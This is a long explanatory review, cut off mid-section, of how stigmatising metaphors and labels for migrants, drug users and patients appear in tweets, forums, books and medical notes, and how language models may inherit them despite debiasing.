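# Stigmatising metaphors that AI language models inherit from their training text

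## What an inherited metaphor is, and what debiasing means

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting words in large amounts of human text, such as web forums, old books, newspapers and medical writing. They pick up facts from this text, and also habits of speech, some of which demean people. *When People are Floods* (Mendelsohn and Budak, 2025) introduces its study of American tweets with the example of migrants who "pour" into a country and "infest" it. *Words Matter* (UNITE, 2023), a presentation on language in health care, compares a hospital note in which a man "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" with a neutral version that reads "still has 10/10 pain".

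The verbs about migrants are metaphors because they describe people as a liquid or an infestation. The hospital note contains no metaphors. "Insisting" is used literally there, and it does harm by implying that the man's word is open to doubt.

A metaphor is inherited when a model uses it, or reasons with it, because it was frequent in the text the model learned from. This cause is hard to establish, since a model may also repeat a phrase because a user wrote it first. Debiasing is any step that developers take to reduce bias in a model. Residue is any stigmatising language or association that researchers can still measure afterwards.

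### How metaphor works

The standard account comes from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who argued in 1980 that metaphor is part of thought as well as style. People understand an abstract subject by borrowing the structure of a concrete one. A metaphor borrows from a source domain to describe a target. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) gives the example of ideas described as food: speakers "digest" information, praise a "meaty" book and dismiss "warmed-over" theories. In Lakoff and Johnson's view, all these phrases come from a single mental mapping from food to ideas.

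A mapping carries only some features of the source domain over to the target, so it highlights part of the target and hides the rest. Calling an economic crisis a storm implies that nobody can stop it, while calling it a disease suggests that a government might cure it. Water metaphors for migrants present the country as a container under pressure, which brings to mind a stronger wall as the remedy. They hide the fact that migrants have families and reasons for moving, and may have a claim to asylum. Vermin and parasite metaphors, as Mendelsohn and Budak note, make extermination look like a plausible response.

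"A wave of immigration", though, is a conventional metaphor, so common that speakers rarely notice the comparison to water. Mendelsohn and Budak cite research that found water metaphors across the political spectrum, including in the work of writers who favour immigration. Anyone who wants to remove such language therefore can't rely on a hostile tone to find it.

A metaphor doesn't need metaphorical words. A reporter who covers an election purely by who is ahead in the polls treats it as a race, even without writing "neck and neck". Brugman and colleagues therefore distinguish metaphorical framing through words from metaphorical framing through concepts. How strongly a metaphor affects people depends partly on which kind of framing it is.

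### Labels, framing words and stigma

Research on demeaning language often mixes metaphors with stigmatising labels and framing words. A stigmatising label, such as "addict" or "illegal alien", makes a single trait stand for the whole person. A framing word is an ordinary word that casts doubt or blame. Participants in *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes*, a qualitative study, wanted clinicians to replace "complains", "denies", "claims" and "refuses" with words such as "reports" and "did not tolerate". *Beyond Words*, an article on medical education, gives a subtler example, contrasting a patient who arrives "with 10/10 pain" with one "stating he has 10/10 pain". The first wording presents the pain as a fact, and the second presents it as a possibly suspect story. In *Health Care Practitioner Bias and Access to Inpatient Rehabilitation Services*, a note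 from a real patient record describes an "unrestrained driver who claims being dizzy while driving", which the researchers classed as questioning the patient's credibility.

Metaphors, labels and framing words can all stigmatise. Bruce Link and Jo Phelan defined stigma as labelling, stereotyping, separation, status loss and discrimination occurring together where one side has power over the other. When a patient's chart calls him an addict, the word labels him and brings with it the stereotype of someone who lies to get drugs. It also separates him from the patients whom staff regard as ordinary. He loses status when a doctor gives his account less weight, and he is discriminated against if he then gets less pain relief than another patient would. On this definition, a language model's sentence can supply the label and the stereotype, but the loss of status and the discrimination depend on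 who reads the sentence and what that reader has the power to do. A study that only counts words in a model's output therefore doesn't measure these later components.

The three kinds of wording probably also affect readers in different ways. In a review of research on framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) explain the effect of metaphor chiefly by the structure it gives people to reason with. Labels work more through feeling. In one experiment they describe, people expressed more negative attitudes to immigration when the text used "illegal aliens" rather than "noncitizens". Even a neutral-looking word can take on a tone from the words that usually surround it. For example, readers judged a man to be colder and less competent when he was said to have come home "utterly" changed rather than "totally" changed. Flusberg and colleagues add that several mechanisms can operate at once,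 so the division is not strict.

There is some direct evidence about labels in medicine, though it is not evidence about metaphor. A workshop guide for health professionals, also titled *Words Matter*, reports that mental health professionals who read about a "substance abuser" made more character judgments and recommended more punitive measures than those who read about a "substance user". *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* cites a survey of 655 emergency doctors in which those who used the word "sickler" were more likely to hold negative attitudes toward patients with sickle cell disease. The survey cannot show whether the word or the attitude came first.

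Some words are borderline cases. "Leech", for a migrant or a person on benefits, is both a label and a metaphor. "Noncompliant" names a type of patient, and participants in the documentation study listed it among the labels, but much like "refuses", it implies that a missed treatment is the patient's fault.

### Do metaphors change what people think?

Lakoff and Johnson's case rested largely on the analysis of language, and critics wanted experiments. The best-known ones are in Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), in which 485 students read a short report on rising crime in an invented city. Half read "Crime is a wild beast preying on the city of Addison", and the other half read that crime was a "virus infecting" the city. A later phrase continued the metaphor, with crime "lurking in" or "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The crime figures were identical in both versions.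 Asked what Addison should do, the beast group favoured enforcement, such as more police or more jails, in 74 per cent of answers, against 56 per cent in the virus group. The rest of the answers favoured social reform. Most students said the statistics had influenced their answer, and only 15 named the metaphor.

In follow-up experiments in the same paper, changing the single word "beast" to "virus" lowered the share favouring enforcement from 71 to 54 per cent. But when people supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without either word, the two groups answered alike, which suggests that the word has to describe crime to have an effect. The metaphor also made no difference to what people wanted to investigate when it came in the last sentence of the report. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a later paper by the same two psychologists, found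 the effect even among readers who could not remember which metaphor they had seen.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, questioned the design. Nobody had read a version without a metaphor, so the results couldn't show whether the beast metaphor pushed people towards enforcement or the virus metaphor drew them away from it. The metaphor was supposedly confined to one word, but the text also said that the city had once been "in good shape" before its "defense systems" weakened and it "succumbed" to crime. Steen and colleagues ran four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, and added a version that called crime simply "a problem". The last experiment kept 1,026 participants, enough to detect a small effect. The metaphor made no difference in any of the four. In the two experiments that measured opinion both before and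 after reading, the report increased support for enforcement whichever version people read.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that one of the answer options had changed its meaning. Earlier raters had placed neighbourhood watch programmes at 59 on a 100-point scale, on the enforcement side; raters in 2014 put them at 37, on the reform side. After recoding that option, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found a small effect both in the largest of Steen and colleagues' experiments and in a new one of their own. Across the two, 34.0 per cent chose enforcement after reading "beast" and 29.6 per cent after reading "virus". Recoding the data after a failed replication is not very reassuring, and under the old coding the combined data ran opposite to the prediction. A further experiment avoided the problem by offering only two options,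 street patrols or school reform. In that experiment, 61.0 per cent chose patrols after "beast" and 53.4 per cent after "virus". The gap was under eight points, compared with eighteen in the original experiment, although the students in 2011 had written their own proposals.

A German replication was inconclusive. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, analysed answers from 115 people and found the effect with a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. When they included mixed answers, as the original analysis had, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

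The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis by Brugman and colleagues, who pooled 91 experiments on political topics with 34,783 participants. They included only experiments with a non-metaphorical version for comparison, which excluded the 2011 beast and virus study. They measured effects in Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation, where 0.2 is conventionally small. The overall effect was 0.11, with 0.22 for framing through concepts and 0.04 for framing through metaphorical words. Effects were larger in journal articles than in dissertations and other outlets (0.13 against 0.05). That difference just missed statistical significance, but it fits a tendency for null results to go unpublished.

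In these figures, metaphorical words hardly changed attitudes, such as support for a policy (0.03), but they had a larger effect on beliefs (0.27, from 16 studies). This matters for stigma because the beliefs include who is to blame and how threatening something is. The beast and virus experiments measured policy preference, so they may have missed the harm.

Experiments on immigration have had equally mixed results. Mendelsohn and Budak cite studies in which animal metaphors raised support for restricting immigration and water metaphors raised support for a border wall. They also cite studies in which blatant metaphors made right-wing readers less supportive of the harsher position. It seems that a single metaphor changes most readers' views slightly or not at all, and that the effect depends on the reader.

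It is unclear how far the experiments on people apply to language models. Participants read the metaphor once or twice, while a model's training text may contain "wave of immigration" many thousands of times. *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses the beast and virus metaphors to illustrate how a model's advice on crime can become harsher or more constructive depending on the metaphor. That observation needs its own tests, because the dispute about human readers neither supports nor undermines it.

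### How a model learns a way of speaking

Developers collect text, clean it and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token the human writer actually used more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token. It is close to zero when p is near 1 and large when p is near 0. After training on trillions of tokens, the model continues text much as people do.

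That penalty doesn't distinguish fair descriptions from demeaning ones. If writers often follow "a wave of" with "immigrants", the model lowers its penalty by learning to do the same, whether the phrase came from a hate forum or a respectable newspaper.

The model also learns a word embedding for each token, a list of numbers that places the token close to others with similar uses. If writers describe migrants and rivers with the same verbs, the embeddings can reflect this. In older systems, the embedding was the system's only information about a word. Current models start from the embedding, and later layers of the network revise it to suit the sentence, so "pour" has a different list of numbers next to "tea" than next to "border".

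A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse requests. Developers therefore fine-tune it on a much smaller body of material, training it on examples of good answers and rewarding it for replies that people prefer. They also reward many recent models for solving problems correctly after writing out a reasoning trace, the text in which a model works towards an answer. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights. It could overwrite an old habit of speech, or only make the habit less likely to surface in the situations that the fine-tuning examples covered. Hu and colleagues intervene in pretraining and fine-tuning separately, which makes it easier to tell where a metaphor's influence comes from.

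### Five kinds of debiasing

Developers can try to reduce bias at several points along this path. Each of the five common methods may have a weakness when a metaphor consists of ordinary words. These weaknesses are hypotheses based on how the methods work, and only measurement can show whether they are real.

Developers filter the training text before the model sees it, discarding documents that contain listed slurs or that a classifier scores as toxic. No list of slurs includes "pour", "wave" or "burden", and a filter strict enough to catch them would also remove weather reports and recipes. The problem is large because metaphor makes up as much as 10 to 20 per cent of natural discourse, according to Thibodeau and Boroditsky.

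Editing word vectors removes a bias from the embeddings. In the simplest version, researchers find a direction b in the embedding space that captures the bias, such as the average difference between words for men and words for women, and remove it from each word that should be neutral. If v is the word's vector and b has length one, the new vector is v − (v · b)b, which has no component along b. This works only if the bias lies along a direction researchers can identify. Gender offers convenient pairs such as "he" and "she", but a "flood" of migrants has no obvious opposite. The metaphor may also arise only when the words combine, in which case no single word's vector contains it.

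Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through examples and rewards. It may miss some metaphors because the people who judge the replies don't notice them. Raters will mark down a reply that calls migrants vermin, but a rater who has never noticed that "a wave of immigration" compares immigration to water has no reason to mark that phrase down, so the model gets no signal to change.

A guardrail model is a separate model that screens what users send or what the main model writes, and blocks anything it scores as harmful. It does not change the main model. If its training examples were mostly threats, slurs and open abuse, it would probably score "new arrivals continue to pour into the city" as harmless. The sentence is nearly harmless on its own. Any harm builds up over many such sentences, so a guardrail that judges one reply at a time would miss it.

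The easiest method is to give the model an instruction when it is used, for example to avoid stigmatising language. This leaves the weights unchanged and only adds text for the model to take into account. To comply, the model has to recognise that "pour in" falls under the instruction. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, give some reason to doubt that it will. They asked seven openly available models whether one sentence followed from another, using sentences with metaphors and literal paraphrases of them. The best model averaged 92 per cent on the metaphors and 86 per cent on the paraphrases, the reverse of what one would expect if metaphor were the main difficulty. They concluded that shared wording and sentence length influenced the scores more than metaphor did. However, they did not test whether models can spot a demeaning metaphor, and today's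 models are considerably stronger than the ones they used.

Debiasing might also affect more metaphors than these hypotheses predict. Slurs and vermin metaphors often occur in the same hostile texts, so a model that learns to avoid the slurs may also learn to avoid the vermin metaphors. If so, the metaphors most likely to survive are those that friendly writers also use, such as the wave metaphor.

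## What text studies find in forums, old books and medical notes

Researchers know a good deal about how people write about migrants, drug users and patients, but much less about how much of that writing is in any particular model's training text.

### What goes into a training set

The companies behind the leading chatbots do not publish a breakdown of their training text, but some developers of open models do. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a pretraining set of 5.93 trillion tokens called Dolma 3 Mix. Web pages make up 76.1 per cent of it, academic PDFs 13.6 per cent and computer code 6.9 per cent. Most of the rest is mathematics. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04 per cent. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of experimental language models published in November, was trained on the same mix in nearly the same proportions.

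This breakdown doesn't list forums, books or biomedical writing separately. Forum threads are grouped with news sites and online shops as web pages, and medical papers are included in the academic PDFs. Forum text is listed separately only in midtraining, a shorter stage after pretraining for which the Olmo developers selected 100 billion tokens. Synthetic questions and answers based on Reddit posts made up 5.9 per cent of that stage. Converting posts into this format may remove or preserve the posters' metaphors.

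Smaller research mixes of training text list forums and books among their sources. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes a 60-billion-token mix that is 11.9 per cent Reddit, 8.8 per cent news, 8.1 per cent books and 3.5 per cent academic papers. The researchers built it for experiments on small models, so its shares are a poor guide to what commercial chatbots are trained on.

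Copyright also affects which texts go into training data. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) contains eight terabytes of text from 30 sources that are in the public domain or openly licensed. Its forum text comes from StackExchange's question-and-answer sites, GitHub code discussions and Ubuntu chat logs, but not from Reddit. Its medical text consists of open articles from PubMed Central, a US government archive. It also includes books published before 1929, whose American copyright has expired, and British parliamentary debates from 1918 onwards. A developer who wants to avoid copyright disputes may therefore end up with less of today's casual talk and more old prose. Kandpal and colleagues also repeated their smaller sources about six times in a training run of one trillion tokens, so a source can have more influence than its size suggests.

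The contents of the web portion are hard to determine. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) note in *Organize the Web* that some of the largest web collections come with no summary of what they contain. They trained small classifiers to sort pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, but had to merge comment sections with discussion forums because their labelling models could not reliably distinguish the two. They also calculated which mix of pages would most improve a model's score on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The best mix contained more pages on science, history and health, and more academic writing and question-and-answer forums. A developer trying only to raise a test score can therefore change how much medical and forum text a model is trained on, without considering how the model will describe patients.

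The web portion of Dolma 3 Mix has 4.51 trillion tokens, so even a rare phrase that occurred once in every ten million tokens would appear there about 450,000 times.

### Metaphors for migrants in tweets

Mendelsohn and Budak conducted the most detailed study of metaphor itself. They started with 2.6 million English-language tweets from 2018 and 2019 that contained a word such as "immigration", "illegals" or "undocumented", and randomly sampled 400,000 by users in the United States. They took seven source domains from earlier scholarship.

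| Source domain | Typical wording about immigrants |
|---|---|
| Animal | flocks, swarms, stampedes; "sheltering and feeding" refugees |
| Vermin | infesting or plaguing the country; scurrying in |
| Parasite | leeches, scroungers, freeloaders |
| Physical pressure | a country bursting, or crumbling under the burden |
| Water | floods, tides, waves; pouring in |
| Commodity | a cheap source of labour; being processed at the border |
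| War | an invading army; hordes marching in |

Each tweet received a score for each domain, and each score has two parts. For the word part, a language model lists the metaphorical words in the tweet and assigns each to a domain. The number of words in a domain is then divided by the natural logarithm of the tweet's length plus one:

word score = metaphorical words ÷ ln(total words + 1)

A six-word tweet with one water metaphor, such as "flooding", scores 0.51 for water (1 ÷ ln 7) and zero for vermin. The logarithm softens the effect of length. A tweet with two metaphors scores 0.91 if it has eight words and 0.54 if it has forty. Dividing by the word count would have made the shorter tweet five times as metaphorical as the longer one, which Mendelsohn and Budak thought implausible.

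The other part of the score is meant to detect metaphors that don't depend on a single word. Mendelsohn and Budak wrote 104 example sentences, between 8 and 22 for each domain, that sound metaphorical but say little else, such as "they flood in". The program SBERT turns each sentence and tweet into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the tweet's list and the average list for the domain, and it is higher when the two are closer in meaning. Early trials instead compared tweets with the word "water" alone, which favoured literal uses, such as migrants crossing the sea. The final score is the sum of the word score and the similarity score.

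To check the method, Mendelsohn and Budak asked people to judge 1,600 tweets, with about eight judgments for each. The judges often disagreed, scoring 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two of the researchers, working from a written guide on a sample of 80 tweets, reached 0.67. Mendelsohn and Budak treat the disagreement as information and use the share of judges who saw a metaphor as the correct answer. That is sensible for conventional metaphors, which many attentive readers will miss, though some of the disagreement may still be due to carelessness.

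Accuracy here is the chance that the method scores a metaphorical tweet above a non-metaphorical one, so guessing would give 0.5. When a tweet counted as metaphorical if at least 30 per cent of judges said so, the version that used OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.73, and similarity scores alone reached 0.63. When the threshold was 80 per cent, the GPT-4o version reached 0.87. The method is therefore much better at finding metaphors that nearly everyone notices than ones that only some readers notice. Current models are stronger than GPT-4o and might narrow that gap, but people would still disagree about which tweets are metaphorical.

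Conservative authors scored higher for metaphor than liberal ones in all seven domains. The difference was largest for war and water, and smallest for the three creature domains of animals, vermin and parasites. Among conservatives, those with stronger ideology used more metaphors of every kind. Liberals further to the left used fewer water and commodity metaphors than moderates did, but more creature metaphors. Tweets with creature metaphors also had more retweets, mainly when the author was liberal. These are associations, and Mendelsohn and Budak do not claim that the metaphors caused the retweets. They estimated ideology from the accounts' social networks.

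The researchers read the 25 highest-scoring liberal tweets in each domain to find out why liberals would compare migrants to animals. Some users just used the metaphor, as in a "wave" of migrants. Others used it in sympathy, and one complained that "they hunt them like animals, they cage them like animals". Others quoted conservative politicians to condemn them, or turned the insult on an opponent, calling Melania Trump a "tick".

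A tweet that quotes the word "infestation" to attack it still trains a model to place "infestation" near "immigrants". The model may also learn that the word often appears with quotation marks and anger, and so learn something about how people regard the metaphor. Counting metaphors can't separate these two effects.

Searching for seven listed domains also finds only the metaphors that earlier scholars thought to look for. *Discovering Conceptual Metaphors Across Topics and Media Types* (Leto, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses no preset list. Its program pairs each metaphorical verb with the noun it describes, uses a language model to work out what the pairing implies, and groups pairs with similar implications. In political podcasts, it found metaphors that a researcher studying dehumanisation would not have listed, such as news stories as weapons. It was less reliable on immigration, where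 it used some of the same tweets as Mendelsohn and Budak. Judges rated its interpretations there 3.76 out of 5, compared with more than 4 for news articles on abortion and gun control.

### Stigma in Reddit posts about drug use

Bouzoubaa, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2024) did a similar study of forum posts about drugs, but examined labels and attitudes rather than metaphors. For their paper, also titled *Words Matter*, they collected posts from four Reddit communities that are not about drugs. Two of them, r/unpopularopinion and r/offmychest, are for airing opinions and personal troubles, and the other two, r/medicine and r/nursing, are for health workers. The researchers left out drug users' own communities because they were studying how outsiders talk, and because drug users there often turn the stigma on themselves.

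GPT-3.5 picked out 33,064 posts that mentioned drugs, and GPT-4 confirmed about half of them. GPT-4 then searched the confirmed posts for stigma, using categories from Link and Phelan's definition, such as labelling and stereotyping, and identified 3,207 stigmatising posts. That is about a fifth of the confirmed drug posts, but only one in 370 or one in 470 of all posts, depending on which of the paper's two totals is right. One post begins "I have no empathy for drug addicts" and later puts the word "disease" in quotation marks.

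Of the stigmatising posts, 1,218 mentioned stimulants, 818 cannabis and 769 narcotics. In two thirds of the posts about stimulants, the writer directed the stigma at other people. Posts about depressants contained slightly more self-stigma than stigma towards others. Only 41 posts mentioned drugs that reverse an overdose, such as naloxone, but in 38 of them the writer stigmatised other people. The sample is too small for a firm conclusion, but it suggests that people can face contempt for receiving a life-saving treatment.

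The results depend heavily on how GPT-4 classified stigma. Human annotators needed several rounds on a sample of 200 posts before they agreed reasonably well. The results also depend on the choice of communities, and r/unpopularopinion is not a neutral sample of Reddit. Still, the posts show that stigma towards drug users appears in large general communities as well as hate forums. Bouzoubaa and colleagues also cite research from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which found that stigmatising language about drug use had become less common in traditional media and more common on social media. If that is right, a model trained on more forum text and less news will be trained on more of this language.

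### A century of speeches and books

Old text matters because developers can use it freely and its prejudices are often more open. Mendelsohn and Budak summarise an earlier project on metaphors for immigrants, *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches* by Dallas Card and colleagues (2022), to which Mendelsohn also contributed. The project used BERT, an early language model that learned by filling in blanked-out words. In outline, the method hides the word for immigrants in a sentence and checks how high a probability BERT assigns to a non-human word in its place. If a speaker says that immigrants are "pouring across the border", the hidden word could plausibly be "water", so the sentence scores higher for that comparison.

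Card and colleagues found that Republicans had become more likely than Democrats to use such metaphors in recent decades. Over the whole period, according to the paper's title, the framing of immigration grew more positive but also more polarised. An average over a whole collection can therefore improve while one part of it gets worse. With this method, nobody has to list metaphorical words in advance, but it works only where a speaker explicitly mentions immigrants. BERT also learned from Wikipedia and books, so its predictions of which words fit depend partly on those texts.

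Researchers have traced stereotypes of 58 stigmatised groups through English-language books from 1900 to 2000, using a separate set of word embeddings for each decade. For each group and decade, they took the ten character traits, from a list of 414, whose embeddings were closest to the group's names, and averaged how positive or negative those traits were. In 1900, the closest traits for homeless people included "helpless", "heartless" and "disorderly". The average for homeless people was −0.10 in 1900 and −0.11 in 1950.

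Across all 58 groups, the average became slightly more negative over a hundred years, by an amount the researchers regarded as equivalent to no change. They got the same result with a smaller collection that keeps a steady balance between fiction and non-fiction, so a shift in the kinds of books published doesn't explain it.

The average stayed stable even though many of the words changed. Thirty-three of the groups showed no clear trend of their own. For 13 of those, the traits in 2000 were much the same as in 1900. For the other 20, new traits that were about as negative replaced the old ones. The traits linked to criminals, for instance, changed from "harsh" and "cruel" to "inept" and "immature". A filter based on a list of old insults would miss many of the newer words. Leaving out old books wouldn't help much either, if books from 2000 were on average as negative as books from 1900.

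That conclusion calls for caution because the researchers took their groups from a modern list of stigmatised identities. Such a list would omit any group that lost its stigma during the century, which tilts the result towards persistence. The study also measured which traits go with which groups and did not look for metaphors. It therefore shows that the negative associations a metaphor might express persisted in print, but not whether the metaphors did.

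### Doubt, blame and character in medical notes

Studies of medical notes mostly count framing words and labels. In *Characterization of Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records*, Harrigian, Zirikly and colleagues (2023) searched 128,343 progress notes from the Johns Hopkins hospital system and 331,794 discharge summaries from a hospital in Boston for words that earlier studies had flagged. They kept up to ten words on either side of each match, and annotators, including a physician, labelled about 5,000 examples from each collection.

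The researchers sorted the examples from medical notes into three types. "Credibility and obstinacy" covers wording that casts doubt on what patients say or makes them sound stubborn, such as "claims to see a therapist" or "insists on being admitted". "Compliance" covers whether a patient follows medical advice, as in "mother declines vaccines". "Descriptors" covers the patient's manner and behaviour, and can be negative, such as "drug-seeking behavior", or positive, such as "lovely 80 year old woman".

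*Artificial Intolerance* (2026), a study of how such notes affect language models, names its categories doubt, blame and maligning character, which describe the harm more directly. Doubt undermines the patient's credibility. Blame holds the patient responsible for being ill or for a poor result, for example by presenting a refusal as irresponsible. Maligning character portrays the patient as frustrating or socially undesirable, and includes social details irrelevant to treatment. The two schemes overlap but don't match exactly. Harrigian and colleagues class "insists" under credibility and obstinacy, but in the newer scheme it could count as doubt or maligning character, depending on the sentence.

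Unlike most abusive language, some of this wording records something a doctor needs to know. Harrigian and colleagues stress that clinicians have a duty to document drug use, missed treatment and unreliable histories. If a patient has stopped taking a blood thinner, the next doctor must be told, but it matters whether the note says "noncompliant" or "stopped taking it because of the cost". Deleting every flagged sentence would make the notes less safe.

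The labels also show why a simple word count can mislead. In the Johns Hopkins sample, annotators judged 71 per cent of the compliance examples to be negative, but only 41 per cent of the descriptors. Some matches had nothing to do with the patient, such as insurance "claims". In the credibility group, more than 90 per cent of matches in both collections counted as stigmatising. That figure is probably too high, because annotators could choose only between disbelief, difficulty and exclusion, with no neutral option for a patient who really was insisting.

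Harrigian and colleagues then asked whether doctors use these words differently for different patients. They tried to predict each patient's race and sex from a language model's internal representation of the flagged word in context. After they replaced gendered words such as "husband", the predictions in nearly every test were no better than those based on the flagged word, its label and the medical specialty. Flagged words such as "claims" thus seem to mean the same in a Black patient's notes as in a white patient's. But earlier word counts by Beach and colleagues (2021) and Himmelstein and colleagues (2022), which Harrigian and colleagues cite, found biased wording more often in the records of Black patients than in those of white patients. A model could learn that disparity only if the notes also contained clues to the patient's race.

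### How often the wording appears in records

How often medical notes contain stigmatising language depends on the patients and, even more, on the list of words being counted. For *Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes* (2024), Bradford, Bratches and colleagues reviewed 221 hospital stays in California in 2020. The notes for 64 stays (29 per cent) contained at least one term that the US National Institute on Drug Abuse advises against. The rate varied widely between groups of patients.

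| Patients | Stays with stigmatising wording |
|---|---|
| Used several kinds of drug | 49 of 92 (53%) |
| Did not | 15 of 129 (12%) |
| Homeless | 32 of 57 (56%) |
| Not homeless | 30 of 145 (21%) |
| Chronic pain diagnosis | 11 of 111 (10%) |
| No chronic pain diagnosis | 53 of 110 (48%) |
| White | 35 of 113 (31%) |
| Black | 16 of 77 (21%) |

After adjusting for other differences between patients, Bradford and colleagues found that the odds of stigmatising wording were 7.8 times as high for people who used several drugs and 2.4 times as high for homeless people. The second estimate is uncertain, since the data were compatible with anything from almost no difference to a sixfold one. Race made no statistically significant difference, but the study included only 77 stays by Black patients and could easily have missed a modest difference.

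Of the 66 terms the reviewers recorded, 63 were "abuse", as in "substance abuse", where the guidance prefers "use". The reviewers generally noted only the first term they met in a record, so they may have missed rarer terms further down. Two of the 66 were metaphors, "clean" and "dirty", which describe drug use as filth. Both are conventional, and a clinician may use them without thinking of dirt.

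The word list probably explains the low rate for chronic pain, which is surprising because so many examples of stigmatising notes involve doubt about pain. The guidance concerns terms for addiction, so a reviewer following it would mark "opioid abuse" but would probably pass over "claims her pain is ten out of ten". A study can therefore report a low count even when the notes contain a great deal of another kind of stigma.

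For *Identifying stigmatizing and positive/preferred language in obstetric clinical notes*, Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues (2024) read 1,771 notes about childbirth from two hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They found stigmatising or approving language in 754 notes, or 43 per cent. Of the 963 passages they marked, 757 were stigmatising. More than half of these, 397, concerned what the researchers call marginalised identities, as in a note that introduces a patient as a "Dominican unmarried unemployed female". Another 147 portrayed the patient as difficult, for instance for "poor effort with pushing", and only 51 questioned her credibility.

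Scroggins and colleagues also counted 92 passages that marked privilege, such as a remark that a patient had a "nurturing marriage". Such a remark demeans nobody by itself, but it may show whom staff approve of. Someone who counts only insults would leave it out and report a lower rate, so readers can't tell from the 29 per cent in California and the 43 per cent in the north-east which hospitals write more fairly.

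### How copying spreads a phrase

Medical software makes it easy to copy a phrase from one note to the next. If a doctor writes "drug-seeking" in an admission note, colleagues who update the record each day can copy the previous note and change only the test results, so the phrase may appear in every daily note and again in the discharge summary. When the patient returns a year later, another doctor may read the summary and enter "history of drug-seeking behavior". A reader who finds the phrase in ten places may take one doctor's suspicion for ten separate observations.

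Standard codes can have a similar effect. Bradford and colleagues point out that "abuse" is part of the official names of several diagnoses, so a doctor who uses the term may only be following the coding system. They accept that the word may be weak evidence of the doctor's own attitude.

Each copy is another training example for a language model. Developers remove many duplicates, but a short phrase can survive. The Olmo developers discarded web pages that were identical or nearly so, then cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more. "History of drug-seeking behavior" is about 30 bytes long, so that procedure would leave every copy in place if enough of the surrounding note had changed. Copies can also mislead researchers. If the same patient's copied notes are in both the training and the test data, a detector may look accurate because it was trained on the sentences used to test it. Harrigian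 and colleagues divided their data by patient to limit this problem.

Hospital notes are probably a small part of the pretraining text of general models, since privacy law keeps most of them off the public web. The Olmo developers also removed PDFs that connected medical details with an identifiable person. General models are more likely to pick up clinical wording from journal articles, teaching materials and posts by nurses and doctors. Some specialised models learn from notes directly. ClinicalBERT, which Scroggins and colleagues used as a detector, is a version of BERT trained further on hospital notes. The rates found in medical records are a much better guide to the training text of such models than to that of general models.

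### Why a phrase in the text may not reach the model

These studies examined tweets, Reddit posts, speeches, books and hospital records, which resemble material that a model might be trained on, but none examined the training set of a particular chatbot. How close the resemblance is depends on what developers discard. The Olmo developers began with 252.6 billion web documents and trained on about 3.15 billion, just over 1 per cent. They chose documents partly by topic and by a quality score, and repeated some of the highest-scoring text up to seven times. Each step could make a phrase rarer or more common, even before any filter for toxic language. The training text can differ even between two models trained on the same named collection. *SwaFlow*, for example, kept repeated passages that the Olmo recipe removes.

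A model learns which contexts make a phrase likely, as well as how common the phrase is overall. If "immigrants" often follows "a wave of" in angry political posts but almost never does in refugee charities' reports, a well-trained model will reproduce both patterns. A user who asks for a charity report might never see the phrase, even though the training text contained it thousands of times.

The way software picks words can widen the gap between what a model learned and what it writes. Suppose a model has learned exactly how often a demeaning word and a neutral one appear in some context in its training text, 40 per cent of the time for the demeaning word and 60 per cent for the neutral one. If the software picks words at random according to these odds, the demeaning word will appear in 40 per cent of answers, but if it always picks the likeliest word, the demeaning one will never appear.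 If the odds were reversed, always picking the likeliest word would produce the demeaning one every time. Fine-tuning also changes the odds.

Phrase counts can also miss associations that a model has learned. A model may associate migrants with danger after training on many different sentences, none common enough to stand out in a count, and may express the association in its own words. Counting phrases shows what a model could have learned. To find out whether it learned a phrase, researchers have to change the training text and compare the resulting models.

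## Experiments that trace or change the training text

Training a model twice, once with a phrase in the text and once without it, is expensive, so researchers often start from something odd in a finished model and search the training text for its source. This can show that a model's habits match its training text, but it usually doesn't rule out other explanations.

### An outdated label in a news classifier

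Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI*, studied their own tool for tagging news stories by topic. Its classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, learned from New York Times articles published between 1987 and 2007. The newspaper's staff had labelled these articles by subject, and one label was "blacks", which sounds dated today and sets Black Americans apart. The study covers this label and the associations behind it, but not metaphor. The classifier is also far simpler than a chatbot. It represents each article with word embeddings from Google News text, then gives each of its 600 labels a probability.

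The label must have come from the Times, because the classifier can only use labels from its training data. Times staff had attached it to 22,332 articles, or 1.2 per cent of the collection. They used it less over the years, and the word "blacks" also became rarer in the articles. It was harder to determine what makes the classifier apply the label to a story today.

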